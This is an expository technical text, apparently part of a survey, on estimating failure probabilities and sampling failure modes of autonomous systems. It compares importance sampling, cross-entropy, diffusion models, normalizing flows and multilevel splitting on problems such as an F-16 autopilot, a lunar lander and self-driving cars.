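1. Draw disturbances from $q$, which at first equals $p(x)$, and simulate each one.
2. Keep the fraction with the lowest robustness values, for example the worst 10%. The highest value kept is the threshold $\gamma$. If more than 10% of the runs failed, set $\gamma = 0$ and keep all the failures.
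3. Refit $q$ to the disturbances kept, giving each one the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, because $q$ draws some disturbances more often than $p$ would.
4. Repeat until $\gamma$ reaches zero.

The refit chooses the parameters $v$ that maximize

$$\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\rho(x_i) \le \gamma]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\;\log q(x_i; v).$$

For a normal distribution, this gives the weighted mean and variance of the disturbances kept. In the last round it approximately minimizes the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the failure distribution $\pi$ to $q$,

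$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\log \pi(x) - \log q(x)\bigr],$$

which is zero only if the two distributions agree.

A single normal distribution cannot describe two separate modes. In the two-region example, the best fit has a mean of 2.70 and a standard deviation of 1.68 in $x_1$. About 43% of its samples fail, but the failures in the half-plane have an average $x_1$ of 4.2, compared with 3.28 under the true failure distribution. Only one in 27,000 of its failures lies in the disc, compared with one in nine under the true distribution.

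A mixture of two normal distributions could give each region its own component. But the tester rarely knows how many modes there are, and a component can only move to a mode if some of the kept samples lie near it. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, tested this on a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions, one of them easy to overlook. They used an improved version of the method that replaces the hard threshold with a smooth one, so that every sample contributes to the refit. In the hardest setting, the estimated failure probability was off by an average of 24% over 50 repetitions with three components, and by 31% with six. They attribute the error to samples that missed the third region.

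The three-component estimates varied by only 7% between repetitions, so repeating the procedure would not have revealed that they were wrong.

Their remedy draws the first samples from a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme disturbances much more often than a normal distribution does, then gradually shifts to the ordinary mixture. It also starts with 20 components and deletes unneeded ones. The error fell to 8%.

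### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A neural network can represent failure regions with far more complicated shapes. The sampler that Delecki and colleagues tested on the F-16 autopilot uses a diffusion model. To make training data for it, a program takes a known disturbance $x_0$ and gradually destroys it:

$$x_k \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\sqrt{1-\beta_k}\;x_{k-1},\; \beta_k I\bigr), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

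Each step shrinks the disturbance slightly and adds noise of variance $\beta_k$, until the result is almost entirely standard normal noise. The network learns to undo one step at a time. The tester generates a disturbance by starting from pure noise and applying the network $K$ times.

The network also receives a robustness value $r$ as an input, so the tester can request disturbances that come a certain distance from failure. Training proceeds in rounds:

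1. Draw 10,000 disturbances from $p(x)$, simulate them, and train the network on the disturbances and their robustness values.
2. Set the threshold $r_i$ to a quantile of these values, such as the median.
3. For each new sample, pick a target at random between zero and $r_i$ and have the network generate a disturbance for it.
4. Simulate the new disturbances. Their true robustness values may differ from the targets.
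5. Add them to the data from earlier rounds and retrain on everything at or below the current threshold $r_i$.
6. Lower the threshold to the same quantile of the new values, but never below zero. Stop when it reaches zero.

The random targets in step 3 split the effort between failures and near misses, which the network can already generate more reliably. On a two-dimensional test problem, removing the robustness input increased the number of rounds from four to eight and made the samples slightly worse.

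Unlike the cross-entropy method, this procedure uses no weights, and $p(x)$ enters only through the first batch. An exact network would still produce samples for each target in the right proportions, and training on them would preserve those proportions. But a real network makes errors, and if one round draws too many samples from one mode, no later step corrects the imbalance.

A smaller mismatch arises because a network asked for a robustness value of exactly zero should return disturbances that only just fail. In the half-plane, these would all have $x_1 = 3$, while true failures have an average $x_1$ of 3.28. The mismatch disappears when every failure has a robustness value of zero, as when the value is the gap between two cars.

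### Results and the two metrics

To judge the samples, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 true failures per problem from random runs and compared their trajectories with those of 1,000 samples from each method. Around each true failure they drew a ball that reaches to its fifth-nearest true neighbour. They then computed two metrics, which Naeem and co-authors had proposed for generative models in 2020:

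- *Coverage* is the share of balls that contain at least one generated sample. It is low if the generator misses part of the failure distribution.
- *Density* is the average number of balls that a generated sample falls into, divided by five. It is low if the generator produces failures unlike the true ones, and it can exceed 1.

The experiments compared the diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, with two normal components, and with adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure. All three methods had the same number of simulations, and the table gives averages over five repetitions. In the lander problem, noise affects a lunar lander's measurements of its horizontal position and orientation at 200 time steps, and a failure is a landing outside the pad.

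| Problem | Method | Samples that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, 1,200 dimensions | Diffusion | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| Lander, 400 dimensions | Diffusion | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing made the system fail more often than the diffusion model did, but it covered only 3% of the true failures. A method can easily achieve a high failure rate by repeating one failure. The cross-entropy method's coverage on the F-16 varied widely between repetitions, with an average of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.36, so some repetitions covered much of the distribution and others almost none.

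The diffusion model's coverage of 0.98 on the F-16 is as high as one could expect, because a second set of 1,000 true failures would average about 0.97. A ball is empty when the five points nearest to its centre all come from the reference set. For two equally large sets of true failures, the probability of this is $1/2^5$, or about 3%.

But the F-16 result is little evidence of whether the method can find separate failure modes. Delecki and colleagues looked for clusters among the disturbances generated for the four vehicle and robot problems and found them only for the pendulum and the lander, with two clusters each. The lander is therefore a harder test than the F-16, and coverage on it was 0.88.

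These metrics, like the grid-based coverage score in the Markov chain experiments, are poor at detecting wrong proportions. A generator that reproduced each part of the two-region example perfectly but drew half its failures from the disc would still have a density of about 1 and a coverage of about 0.90.

The metrics also require a reference set of true failures, which can take far more computation to collect than the generator takes to train. Delecki and colleagues trained the lander model with 100,000 simulations but ran 2×10⁹ for its reference set, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. The F-16 reference set took less than five core-days, because F-16 failures are about 200 times as common. When failures are too rare for random runs to supply a reference set, a tester cannot use these metrics to check the generator.

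### Collisions at an intersection

The F-16 always starts in the same attitude, but cars reach an intersection at different speeds and distances. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* therefore adds the starting positions and velocities to the network's inputs. In its scenario, a self-driving car approaches from the south while another vehicle comes from one of four directions. The disturbance is the error in the self-driving car's measurements of the other vehicle's relative position and velocity, and a failure is a collision. The researchers trained one diffusion model for each direction and compared it with a cross-entropy method that used a normal distribution.

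| Other vehicle comes from | Random runs that fail | Diffusion samples that fail | Density, diffusion | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 21% | 0.90 | 0.80 | No failures found |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.6% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The gain in efficiency varies with the direction the other vehicle comes from. The model's samples fail about 150,000 times as often as random runs when the vehicle comes from the south, but only six times as often when it comes from the north, after 90 hours of training. Random simulation may be the better choice in the northern case, since its failures are exact draws from the failure distribution.

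Coverage from the west was only 0.43, so more than half of the true failures had no generated failure nearby. The high density of 0.87 does not reflect these misses, because density measures only whether the generated failures are realistic.

The model missed a few trajectories from the south that had unusual sideways movement. The researchers traced this movement to abnormal steering after the collision and considered such trajectories very rare. They may not matter much to a designer, because the steering didn't contribute to the crash. But these few trajectories can't explain the coverage of 0.80, which means that about 200 of the 1,028 reference failures had no generated neighbour. Collecting the reference failures took 707 million simulations.

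### Normalizing flows

With a diffusion model it is hard to compute how likely the model was to generate a given sample. A *normalizing flow* makes this easy. It draws $z$ from a simple distribution $q_0$, usually normal, and transforms it with an invertible function $x = f(z)$ that a neural network defines. The density of the result is

$$q(x) = q_0\bigl(f^{-1}(x)\bigr)\,\bigl|\det J_{f^{-1}}(x)\bigr| .$$

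The determinant accounts for stretching. If $f$ doubles a single number, it spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density halves. Since $q(x)$ is known, the tester can weight each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$ to correct for failure modes that the flow samples too often or too rarely. The weights can't recover a mode that the flow never samples.

A flow is a continuous invertible function, so it can't split one connected region into two. If it starts from a single normal distribution, it leaves a thin bridge of samples between separate failure modes. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, start from several normal distributions and send all of them through one shared flow. In each round they draw about 100 disturbances, simulate them and update the flow, without needing gradients from the simulator. They recommend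 at least 1,000 rounds, or 100,000 simulations.

The training objective combines two divergences. The first, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| q)$, is the one that the cross-entropy method minimizes, and it becomes infinite if $q$ gives no probability to part of the failure distribution. The other swaps the roles:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log q(x) - \log \pi(x)\bigr].$$

This average is over the flow's own samples, so missing a mode increases the divergence very little. In the two-region example, a generator that reproduced the half-plane perfectly but omitted the disc would have a divergence of 0.12, compared with zero for a perfect generator. Helal and Elvira give the first divergence more weight early in training to find the modes, then increase the weight of the second to fit them closely. A repulsion term also pushes the starting distributions apart.

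The first divergence is also estimated from samples, so it protects against missed modes only if the samples reach them. Helal and Elvira therefore draw 30% to 50% of the early disturbances from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution and later reduce that share to between 5% and 15%. This suits problems with few dimensions. If each disturbance consists of 100 numbers and the Cauchy scale is one standard deviation, a typical draw has about six numbers more than ten standard deviations from zero. Under a normal disturbance model, even one such number practically never occurs. The final estimate of the failure probability uses samples only from the learned mixture, so it omits any mode the mixture hasn't learned.

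### Learning from one recorded failure

After a real accident, there may be no simulator that can produce more failures. In *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) fit a normalizing flow to the few failures on record and use it to infer the hidden conditions behind them. In one test they used 10 normal flights of an unmanned aircraft and 58 data points from a single flight with a failed control surface.

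A flexible model overfits when it has so little data. It has been proved that, for widely spaced data points, the best-fitting density is a set of narrow spikes on those points, and that averaging many models trained on random resamples produces the same spikes. Penalizing the model for differing from normal operation can help, but the tester has to guess how strong to make the penalty. If it is too weak, the spikes return, and if it is too strong, the model describes normal operation instead of the failure.

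Their solution is to train one flow on both kinds of data, with a label as an extra input. The label is zero for normal data and different for each of five random resamples of the failure data. They then search for the label that best fits all the failures together. On a held-out second failed flight, this method scored 7.55 on a measure related to log-likelihood. An average of separately trained flows scored 6.65, and the best penalized model scored 3.26.

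They also studied the Southwest Airlines breakdown of December 2022, using four disrupted days for training and four for testing. For the first days of the crisis, the model inferred growing shortages of aircraft at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix. Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but nearly half of the aircraft bound for them pass through Denver or Chicago Midway, which had severe weather. This is a plausible account of how the delays spread. The method doesn't estimate how likely such a breakdown is. The test days came from the same crisis, so they can't show whether the model would recognize a different kind of failure.

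*Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to traffic. Its model compresses each scenario to a short code and learns to move the codes of ordinary scenarios towards those of dangerous ones, of which it has comparatively few examples. Moving a code only part of the way gives a less dangerous scenario.

### Failure modes missing from the training data

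A generator trained on known failures can interpolate between them and vary them, but it has no information about a failure mode that never appeared in its data. This limitation applies fully to models trained once on recorded accidents. It applies less to methods that train in rounds, because near misses can lead them to failures that aren't yet in their data.

In the two-region example, the robustness value is the distance to the nearest failure. About 800 of the first 10,000 random disturbances lie within one unit of the disc's centre, and their low robustness values draw the generator towards it. If the value were instead $3 - x_1$ everywhere outside the disc, it would not depend on the distance to the disc, and the generator could learn about the disc only from disturbances that land in it. The first 10,000 disturbances would contain 1.7 of these on average, and would contain none with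 a probability of 18%. Later rounds would move towards $x_1 = 3$ and away from the disc, so a mode missed at the start would probably stay missed. If the disc had a tenth of its area, the first batch would miss it 84% of the time.

Experiments with *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* show both dependencies, although this method stops at the first failure. It trains a diffusion model on random runs and then steers it with a learned robustness score. For one speed requirement on a car's automatic transmission, it found a counterexample in 2 of 10 attempts after training on 500 runs and in all 10 after training on 4,000. For two requirements on how long a gear stays engaged, it found none even with 4,000 runs, because many inputs had the same robustness value and the score could not guide the search.

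Fresh random runs can check for failure modes that the generator misses, without relying on the generator itself. For the F-16, another 100,000 runs, as many as the training used, would contain about 11 failures. If all 11 resembled failures that the generator produces, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the missed modes account for less than about 24% of all failures. For the lander, 100,000 random runs would most likely contain no failures.

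## Estimating how often a system fails

Plain Monte Carlo, the simplest way to estimate the failure probability, divides the number of failures in $N$ random runs by $N$. Failures are too rare for random runs to provide a check on the lander's generator, and the same rarity limits this estimate.

### The cost of random runs

The typical relative error of this estimate, which O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, derive from the central limit theorem, is

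$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P_F}{N P_F}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N P_F}} .$$

The product $N P_F$ is the expected number of failures, so accuracy depends on how many failures the tester sees. A hundred failures give a relative error of about 10%, whether they took ten thousand runs or a billion. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁶, a hundred failures take about 10⁸ runs, or more than three years at one run per second. The number of noise values doesn't appear in the formula, so plain Monte Carlo works as well with 1,200 of them as with two.

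Often the tester sees no failure at all, and the estimate is zero. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, warns of this for systems with very rare failures. Zero is a poor estimate, but a clean record still supports an upper limit. A system with failure probability $P_F$ gets through $N$ independent runs without failing with probability $(1-P_F)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

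$$P_F \lesssim \frac{3}{N}$$

with 95% confidence. Ten thousand clean runs therefore support the claim that the system fails less than three times in ten thousand. They can't distinguish a rate of one in a hundred thousand from a rate of one in a billion. If one of the runs had failed, the limit would rise to $4.7/N$.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company should deploy the car only if its accident rate is below 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show this by the rule above, the company would have to drive the car 300 million miles without an accident, and start again after any software change that might affect safety.

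A test with no failures can easily mislead. For example, after about 300,000 episodes of training to stand, a simulated humanoid still fell an average of once every 110,000 episodes. A test as long as the whole training would have had a 6.5% chance of recording no fall.

### Importance sampling

The distribution $q(x)$ that importance sampling draws from is called the *proposal*. Each failure gets a weight that undoes the oversampling:

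$$\hat P_F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[\rho(x_i) \le 0], \qquad x_i \sim q .$$

If $q$ produces a disturbance 50 times as often as $p$ does, a failure under that disturbance counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ can produce every failure that $p$ can.

A good proposal can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If the failure region is only the half-plane $x_1 \ge 3$ from the two-region example, the proposal can be a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 centred on $(3, 0)$, the point in the region nearest the origin. Half of the samples then fail, and about 340 runs give an error of 10%, compared with 74,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

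With the disc added back, the tester might build the proposal around a single counterexample. A gradient search from the origin ends at the disc, so the tester centres the same normal distribution on $(-2, 0)$ and draws 100,000 samples. About 125 of them land in the disc, each with a weight of about 0.135, which gives an estimate of 1.7×10⁻⁴. The reported error, calculated from the scatter of the weighted samples, is about 9%, but the true failure probability is 1.52×10⁻³, about nine times the estimate.

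The half-plane is five standard deviations from the centre of the proposal, so only about one draw in 3.5 million lands there. In 97 of 100 repetitions, the tester would see no failure there and get nearly the same wrong answer. In the other three, a single half-plane failure with a weight of at least 3,000 would raise the estimate to at least 0.03, about 20 times the true value. The average over all repetitions is correct, as expected from the theory, but almost no single estimate is close to it. With the same 100,000 runs, plain Monte Carlo would have found about 152 failures and given the right answer to within 8%.

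In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) estimated how often a simulated pendulum falls, which it can do to the left or to the right. They trained a proposal distribution with the cross-entropy method, and it pushed the pendulum in only one direction. Over ten trials, its estimates were 54% too low on average, about what one would expect from missing one of two equally common failure modes. The estimates varied by only five percentage points, so comparing the trials would not have revealed the error.

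One protection is to draw half of the samples from $p(x)$, so that no weight can exceed 2. In the two-region example, the mixture of $p$ and the badly centred proposal gives the right answer with an error of about 11%. Uesato and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for their method, which is to run plain Monte Carlo alongside it and use the plain estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the computation. Neither safeguard finds a missing mode that is too rare for plain Monte Carlo to reach.

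High dimension causes a separate problem, because the weight of a run is a product over all its disturbances. Suppose a proposal makes the standard deviation of every noise value 10% too large, including values that have no influence on failure. Each such value multiplies the number of runs needed by

$$\frac{1.1^2}{\sqrt{2\times 1.1^2 - 1}} \approx 1.015 .$$

For 100 values the factor is 4.6, which is tolerable. For 1,200 values, as in the autopilot test, it is about 90 million.

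### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids weights. It breaks a rare event into a chain of common ones by setting thresholds $L_1 > L_2 > \dots > L_K = 0$ for the robustness value:

$$P_F = P(\rho \le L_1)\,\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(\rho \le L_k \mid \rho \le L_{k-1}) .$$

A probability of 10⁻⁶ becomes six steps of 0.1, and estimating a probability of 0.1 is easy. The procedure chooses the thresholds as it goes:

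1. Draw $N$ disturbances from $p(x)$ and simulate them.
2. Set the threshold so that the 10% of runs closest to failure lie at or below it.
3. Discard the other runs and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ again.
4. Move each copy with a few MCMC steps, rejecting any move that would raise its robustness value above the threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the fractions that survived.

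The last group of samples approximates the failure distribution, so the tester also gets examples of failures.

With 1,000 samples per level, each fraction has a relative variance of $0.9/(0.1 \times 1000) = 0.009$. If the levels were independent, six of them would give a relative error of $\sqrt{6 \times 0.009}$, or about 23%. Plain Monte Carlo needs 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy. Splitting takes 6,000 runs with one move per sample, but the copies then stay very similar and the real error is larger than 23%. With 100 moves per sample, splitting takes about 500,000 runs.

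Structural engineers call the method *subset simulation*, the name Au and Beck gave it in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). Statisticians usually call it adaptive multilevel splitting, and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats the two as the same method. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) refined it. Splitting avoids having to choose a fixed proposal, which Katafygiotis and Zuev had judged practically impossible in such problems.

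Splitting can still lose a failure mode, because it keeps a mode only if some samples are near it at every level. In the two-region example with the original robustness value, it keeps both modes. Of the best 100 among the first 1,000 samples, about 80 lie around the disc and 20 near the half-plane. Both groups have descendants at the next level, and the final level contains about 152 failures, 17 of them in the disc, which is the correct share.

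Suppose the tester multiplies the half-plane's term in the robustness value by ten. The system fails in the same places, but samples near the half-plane seem much further from failure, so only about two of the best 100 samples are near it. In 15% of attempts, none are. The MCMC steps are too short to cross from the disc to the half-plane, so later samples in those attempts never reach it, and the estimate is about 1.7×10⁻⁴, the same wrong answer as before. Here a cautious tester could discover the problem by repeating the procedure, because the other attempts give very scattered results.

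### Experiments from 2018 to 2020

The main experiments on learned systems are several years old and use networks that are small by current standards, but they are still useful for comparing the estimators.

O'Kelly and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a car failed while driving two kilometres of a simulated California highway among five other vehicles. The disturbance consisted of about 500 numbers: the starting positions, directions and speeds of the vehicles, and 404 weights of a neural network that drove the other five. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below a threshold. They trained the proposal with the cross-entropy method and kept it close to the disturbance model, partly so that the other drivers would still behave like people.

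In scenarios drawn from the trained proposal, other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. The proposal also produced many sideswipes, because the researchers measured time to collision from the car's centre, which made a sideswipe count as more dangerous than a head-on or rear-end crash.

With a threshold of 0.14 seconds and a car that relied mainly on lidar, importance sampling gave a failure probability of 2.0×10⁻⁵ from 100,000 runs, with a standard error of 45%. Plain Monte Carlo with as many runs had a standard error of 71%. At 0.20 seconds, where failures were about a hundred times as common, importance sampling had no advantage. The comparison leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs used to train the proposal, five times as many runs as the final estimate used.

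Importance sampling may have underestimated how often a second car, which steered by camera images, failed. Its estimates were lower than those from plain Monte Carlo at all four thresholds. At 0.24 seconds, importance sampling gave 1.9×10⁻⁴ and plain Monte Carlo gave 4.3×10⁻⁴, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. This could be due to chance, especially since the four thresholds share the same runs, but a proposal distribution that misses some failures would produce the same pattern.

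Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, developed a smoother version of splitting. Instead of discarding every run above a threshold, they sample from a series of densities

$$\pi_k(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\bigl(-\beta_k \max(\rho(x), 0)\bigr)$$

and raise $\beta_k$ in stages. Safe runs become gradually less likely, and the sampler can follow the gradient of $\rho$ towards failure. To estimate how much total probability is lost from one stage to the next, they compare samples from both, which is accurate only if the two densities overlap. They therefore train a normalizing flow at each stage to transform the samples into something close to a standard normal distribution, which makes neighbouring stages more alike.

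For each problem, Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table shows the typical relative error over ten trials, computed as the square root of the mean squared error they report.

| Problem | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 dimensions | 3.6×10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
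| Car on a hill, 2 dimensions | 1.6×10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design, 100 dimensions | 2.3×10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design, 100 dimensions | 2.4×10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing agent A, 24 dimensions | About 2.5×10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent B, 24 dimensions | About 9.5×10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

For the car on a hill, plain Monte Carlo probably did better than splitting by luck. Its error was 49%, but by the formula for plain Monte Carlo, the typical error on this problem is at least 79% with at most 100,000 runs. Splitting did about as well as plain Monte Carlo usually would. Sinha and colleagues instead attribute splitting's worse result to a very irregular failure region, in which the random walk moves poorly. Ten trials are few for comparing methods with errors this large.

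Systems with similar average scores can fail at very different rates. The two racing agents earned almost the same average reward on randomly generated tracks, 903 and 899, but agent A failed badly about 2.6 times as often as agent B. Agent A also had two distinct failure modes, while agent B had only one. Plain Monte Carlo with the same budget could not distinguish the two agents at the lowest rewards.

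Uesato and colleagues faced a harder problem, because their simulators reported only whether the agent failed. Without a robustness value, splitting has no near misses to select. They used the agent's own training history instead. Early in training an agent fails often, so they trained a network $f(x)$ on those failures to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions $x$. The proposal is

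$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\sqrt{f(x)} .$$

The square root appears because the outcome is partly random even for fixed starting conditions. If one start fails a hundred times as often as another, oversampling it by a factor of ten makes the best use of the runs. To draw a sample, the tester takes a start from $p(x)$ and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and so avoids simulating most easy starts.

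To come within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time, plain testing needed 11,000 episodes for a car on a simulated racetrack and 510,000 for the humanoid. Testing with the predictor needed 750 and 15,000. Of 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training, 36 never failed in plain testing, so its results could not rank them. The predictor helped select a version more than three times as robust as the one selected by plain testing.

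The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If training removed the old failures and introduced a new kind, the predictor would rate the new kind as safe, so the proposal would rarely sample it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate would then often be too low. They expect the predictor to overestimate risk more often than it underestimates it, because it learns from weaker agents. In these two tasks the estimates agreed with millions of plain runs, so the proposal evidently covered the important failures.

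Webb and colleagues applied splitting to classifiers. On their small collision network, splitting found the counterexamples that random testing had missed, typically in about three seconds per requirement, compared with about three minutes for random testing. Because the procedure would run forever on a network with no counterexamples, they made it stop when the running estimate of the failure probability falls below a chosen minimum, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment.

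They also followed a digit classifier while it trained to resist pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its failure probability fell during training for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data, a rise that tests at 0.1 alone would not have shown.

Splitting is unbiased only if the MCMC steps sample each level perfectly. Webb and colleagues needed more steps for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, which has about a quarter as many input values. Researchers now also apply such estimators to language models, where the disturbance is the user's prompt.

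### Proposals that react to the system

The 2024 work by Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer addresses both the missing mode and the long product of weights. Their proposal doesn't fix the disturbances in advance. At each time step a neural network receives the current state $s_t$ and returns a normal distribution for the next disturbance. The weight of a run is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)} .$$

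For the pendulum, the network learned to push in the direction the pendulum already leans. Random noise determines which way a run starts to lean, so this single rule produces falls on both sides. A normal distribution that does not depend on the state must either favor one direction or be very wide.

Delecki and colleagues train the neural network on runs that approximately follow the failure distribution. An MCMC step with a smoothed version of that distribution as its target accepts or rejects each new run drawn from the proposal distribution. Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, had already suggested a state-dependent proposal distribution, but noted that the size of the state space may limit this approach. The neural network lets Delecki and colleagues use continuous states with up to 13 variables and runs of up to 200 steps.

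Each method had 50,000 runs per trial. The table gives the average relative error over ten trials and its spread.

| Problem | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0×10⁻⁵ | −39% ± 99% | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 5.9×10⁻⁵ | 15% ± 36% | −22% ± 11% | −2% ± 13% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2×10⁻⁵ | 30% ± 55% | −18% ± 50% | −5% ± 27% |
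| F-16 ground collision | 6.6×10⁻⁵ | 39% ± 88% | 63% ± 175% | 6% ± 10% |

On the F-16, the proposal raised the error in the measured roll angle just before the autopilot began to pull up. This delayed the pull-up and caused more crashes. An engineer can use this information even without the estimate.

Each reference value comes from ten million plain Monte Carlo runs. For the pendulum, these runs contain about 196 failures, which makes the reference value uncertain by 7%, more than the method's average error. Failures in all four problems were common enough for plain Monte Carlo to check the method's estimates. The method would save the most work at failure rates of 10⁻⁹, where nobody could check its estimates this way.

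When each run takes a lot of computation, a tester can also fit a *surrogate*, a statistical model of the simulator that runs much faster, and use it to decide which disturbances to run. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) combines a surrogate with importance weights. More recent methods, including those of Gao and Karniadakis (2025) and Helal and Elvira (2026), are mostly designed to keep proposals from missing modes.

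### When the disturbance model is wrong

All these methods estimate the failure probability under $p(x)$, so more runs can't correct a mistake in $p(x)$. In the two-region example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and small changes to that value have large effects on the failure probability.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Failure probability | Share of failures in the disc |
|---|---|---|
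| 0.8 | 1.7×10⁻⁴ | 49% |
| 1.0 | 1.5×10⁻³ | 11% |
| 1.2 | 6.4×10⁻³ | 3% |

Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1.2 multiplies the failure probability by about four, and lowering it to 0.8 divides the probability by about nine. The priorities for repair also change. The two failure modes deserve equal attention at 0.8, but the disc hardly matters at 1.2. A comparison between two systems can reverse too. If one system fails only in the disc and the other only in the half-plane, the second fails eight times as often at a standard deviation of 1, but the first fails more often once the standard deviation falls to just below 0.8.

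Correlations between errors can matter even more than the size of the noise. Suppose a controller averages 100 sensor readings, each with a standard normal error, and fails if the average error exceeds 0.4. If the errors are independent, the failure probability is 3.2×10⁻⁵. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, the probability rises to 2.3×10⁻³, which is 72 times as high. An engineer who checked the readings two at a time would probably not notice a correlation this weak.

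A formal proof depends on its assumptions in the same way. For the car on a hill, Sinha and colleagues used a controller proven to reach the required reward from any starting position in a given range, provided the car starts at rest. When they gave the car a small random starting speed, which the proof didn't cover, the controller failed in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs.

One reply is to estimate $p(x)$ from data. O'Kelly and colleagues built their simulated drivers by training several networks to imitate drivers in highway videos from the US Department of Transportation. They used the differences between the networks to define a distribution over driving styles. This is better than guessing, but ordinary traffic contains few of the extreme manoeuvres that lead to crashes, so the model is least reliable for the behaviour that most affects the estimate. They concede that the failure probability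 is meaningful only as far as $p(x)$ can be learned. They rightly add that their search can still find dangerous scenarios when the model is inaccurate, but those scenarios then have the wrong weights.

A tester can also report a range of estimates, one for each plausible model. With importance sampling, this needs no new simulations, because the tester can reuse the failures already found and replace the weight $p(x)/q(x)$ with $p'(x)/q(x)$ for each alternative $p'$. The table above could come from a single set of runs, as long as the proposal covers the failures that matter under every model. The range reflects only the models the tester includes, so it won't account for correlated errors if the tester never considers them.

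Distributionally robust methods, which Sinha and colleagues mention as a complement to their own, use a whole neighbourhood of models instead of a list:

$$\sup_{p'\,:\;\mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, p)\, \le\, \eta} \; P_{p'}(F) .$$

This bound is the highest failure probability under any model within a chosen distance $\eta$ of $p$, here measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the two-region example, an $\eta$ of 0.075 is just large enough to include noise with a standard deviation of 1.2, and gives a bound of about 3.5%. This bound is safe, but it is more than five times the failure probability at a standard deviation of 1.2 and 23 times the original estimate.

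The bound is so high because the worst model moves probability directly onto the failures, more efficiently than any real change in the noise would. This model also multiplies the probability of every failure by the same factor, so the disc keeps its 11% share and the engineer learns nothing about how the priorities might change. A narrower set of models, such as all normal distributions with a standard deviation of up to 1.2, gives a more useful answer if the engineer can justify the restriction.

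### The simulator and the world

Even with the right disturbance model, an estimate can be wrong if the simulator mispredicts how the system behaves. Real tyres may grip less than simulated ones, or a real camera may respond to low sun differently from the simulated camera. The failure region in the simulator then differs from the real one.

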